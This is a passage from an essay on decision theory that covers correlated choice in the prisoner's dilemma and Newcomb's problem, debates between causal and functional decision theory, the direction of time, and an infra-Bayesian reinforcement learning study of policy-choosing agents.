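*Embedded Agency* reports one idea for dealing with similar agents, which is that an agent fully controls its exact copies and that its control drops off sharply as the correlation weakens. Nobody has worked out the details, but in simple cases one can calculate how much correlation would change a choice. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, let m be the probability that the other player does the same as the agent, whichever act the agent chooses. Then

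U(cooperate) = 2m

U(defect) = m + 3(1 − m) = 3 − 2m.

An agent that takes the correlation into account should cooperate if m is above 0.75. Against an opponent that matches its choice 80% of the time, cooperating is worth 1.6 and defecting 1.4. Soares and Fallenstein also imagine an AI system playing against its programmers, who can predict with 90% accuracy whether it will cooperate. If the programmers make the same choice they expect from the system, cooperating is worth 1.8 and defecting 1.2. If they would defect regardless of their prediction, their accuracy gives the system no reason to cooperate.

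Accuracy can also be misleading. Suppose that 80% of contestants in Newcomb's problem take one box and that an oracle always predicts one-boxing. The oracle is right 80% of the time, but the opaque box is always full, so everyone should take both boxes. A correlation between choice and prediction matters only if people who have the same evidence but choose differently would tend to receive different predictions.

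We have little evidence of such correlations in ordinary life. One critic of non-causal choice grants that CDT fails for perfect copies but thinks such cases arise only when somebody builds them. During the First World War, for example, nobody could build a deterministic twin, and nobody had heard of most of today's decision theory. A person deciding now therefore has little reason to think her choice is linked to a soldier's choice then. The critic allows some present-day exceptions, such as advertisers with far more information and computing power than the people they target.

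A defender of FDT replies that a predictor doesn't have to model a whole mind. Two people who recognize the same simple game may do the same short calculation and reach the same answer, even though they would draw different pictures to make a child laugh. Soares also mentions New Year's resolutions. Someone tempted to break her diet today can expect her future selves to reason as she does, so she can treat the decision as a prisoner's dilemma with them. This may be the most common case of strong correlation, but it isn't good evidence for non-causal choice, because breaking a diet today can also cause later lapses by weakening a habit. It also concerns future choices, whereas an event that happened before anyone could model the agent can be correlated with her choice only in some other way, such as through a common cause like the smoker's gene. FDT tells her to ignore such a correlation,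 and under EDT it may disappear once she examines her own motives.

### The direction of time

Physics may help to explain why people reason causally. The microscopic laws are usually taken to be deterministic and to work equally well forward and backward in time, yet people act for the sake of the future and not the past. According to one physical argument, there is a class of systems that have reversible laws but whose large-scale behavior fits a causal graph, with every arrow pointing from earlier to later. In such a world, an agent can predict the results of interfering with something by setting its value and following the arrows forward.

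The argument includes the suggestion that natural selection could then produce causal decision-makers. In a simple environment, an organism can manage with an instinct such as "always do B". In a complex one, it can't store the best response to every situation, so it does better to imagine being an agent that does A, then one that does B, simulate the results and choose the action whose result it prefers.

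This explains well why holding the past fixed works in everyday life, but the author admits that selection might disfavor causal agents where Newcomb-like problems are common. The proposed method of choosing is also less clearly causal than it looks. If an oracle has already examined what kind of agent someone is, an accurate simulation of being a one-boxer would include a full box. The direction of time doesn't determine whether the simulation should start from the act or from the kind of agent who would do it.

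### Programs that choose policies

In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built agents that choose whole policies and tested them on Newcomb's problem. Infra-Bayesianism is a theory for agents that can't assign sensible probabilities to some of their hypotheses. Such an agent keeps a set of hypotheses and chooses the policy with the best expected reward under the least favorable one.

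In the test, the transparent box always contains $1 and the opaque box contains $10 or nothing. The agent's policy is a probability p of taking only the opaque box. A predictor with accuracy α reads this policy and predicts one-boxing with probability

r = p(2α − 1) + (1 − α).

The average reward is then 10r + (1 − p), so increasing p raises it when 10(2α − 1) is greater than 1, or α is above 0.55. Aryal and colleagues ran the agent at accuracies from 0.5 to 1 and averaged over 1,000 episodes. The agent consistently chose the best policy, taking both boxes below the threshold and one box above it. The best average reward is $6 with a predictor that guesses at random, $5.50 at the threshold and $10 with a perfect predictor. They report that the same approach also finds the best policy in other problems of this type, some of which require the agent to randomize.

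The result is less significant for non-causal choice than it may seem. The agent already knew the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn. The predictor also reads the agent's policy, so the policy causally influences the prediction. MacDermott and colleagues showed that a causal agent that evaluates policies also takes one box. Aryal and colleagues write that CDT would recommend two-boxing, but this is true only if the agent evaluates acts after the prediction. The experiment does show that a program can choose well when others respond to its policy, as human drivers may respond to a self-driving car's driving style. Aryal and colleagues cite earlier work in which agents that learn the value of each action could settle only on ratifiable policies in such environments, and so could miss the best policy.

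Their agent also has a way of taking account of histories that it has ruled out. It represents each hypothesis by a probability measure μ with a weight λ, plus a fixed amount b. When it makes an observation, it updates b by

b → b + λ · μ((1 − L)g),

where L is 1 for histories that fit the observation and 0 for the rest, and g is the total reward in a history. The last term is the expected reward from the histories that the observation rules out. For example, if a fair coin would have brought the agent $40 on tails and it lands heads, $20 stays in the calculation before rescaling. The purpose is to keep the agent's later evaluations consistent with its original plan, which is also the aim of UDT. Aryal and colleagues did not test this in a problem like counterfactual mugging.

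Their other experiments concern caution rather than prediction. In one, an agent repeatedly chooses between two slot machines. One machine pays out more often but, in dangerous worlds, occasionally loses the agent 1,000 points. Regret is how far the agent falls short of the best policy. When 99% of worlds were dangerous but an ordinary Bayesian agent expected only 1% to be, its median regret was 609.6, compared with 9.6 for the infra-Bayesian agent. When the Bayesian agent correctly expected 99% of worlds to be dangerous, both agents had a median regret of 9.6. When 99% of worlds were safe and the Bayesian agent knew this, its median regret was 0.4, compared with 39.6 for the infra-Bayesian agent. Planning for the worst case therefore helped when the Bayesian agent badly underestimated the danger, but it increased regret when nearly all worlds were safe.

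### What would settle the matter

A general method for evaluating impossible alternatives would resolve the main technical doubt. An agent using it should take the $10, recognize a copy of itself in unfamiliar code, and reason sensibly about an opponent that copies it 80% of the time. Until someone finds such a method, a timeless agent depends on its designer to specify what its output is connected to.

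Whether real choices are correlated with predictions strongly enough to matter is partly an empirical question. Researchers could predict people's choices in a Newcomb-like game and compare people who had the same evidence about themselves but chose differently. If the probability of a favorable prediction differed between the two groups by less than the sure payment divided by the prize, even an agent who counted the correlation should take both boxes. That ratio is 0.001 in the usual version and 0.1 in Aryal and colleagues' version, so the answer could depend on the stakes.

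A more informative experiment would require artificial agents to learn from experience that others respond to their policies. It would also pair each agent with a copy whose policy it couldn't causally influence, because a causal agent that chooses policies would then defect, while a timeless agent would cooperate. Cooperating pairs would earn more, but causalists already expect this. They could accept the result and still deny that either copy had a reason to cooperate.
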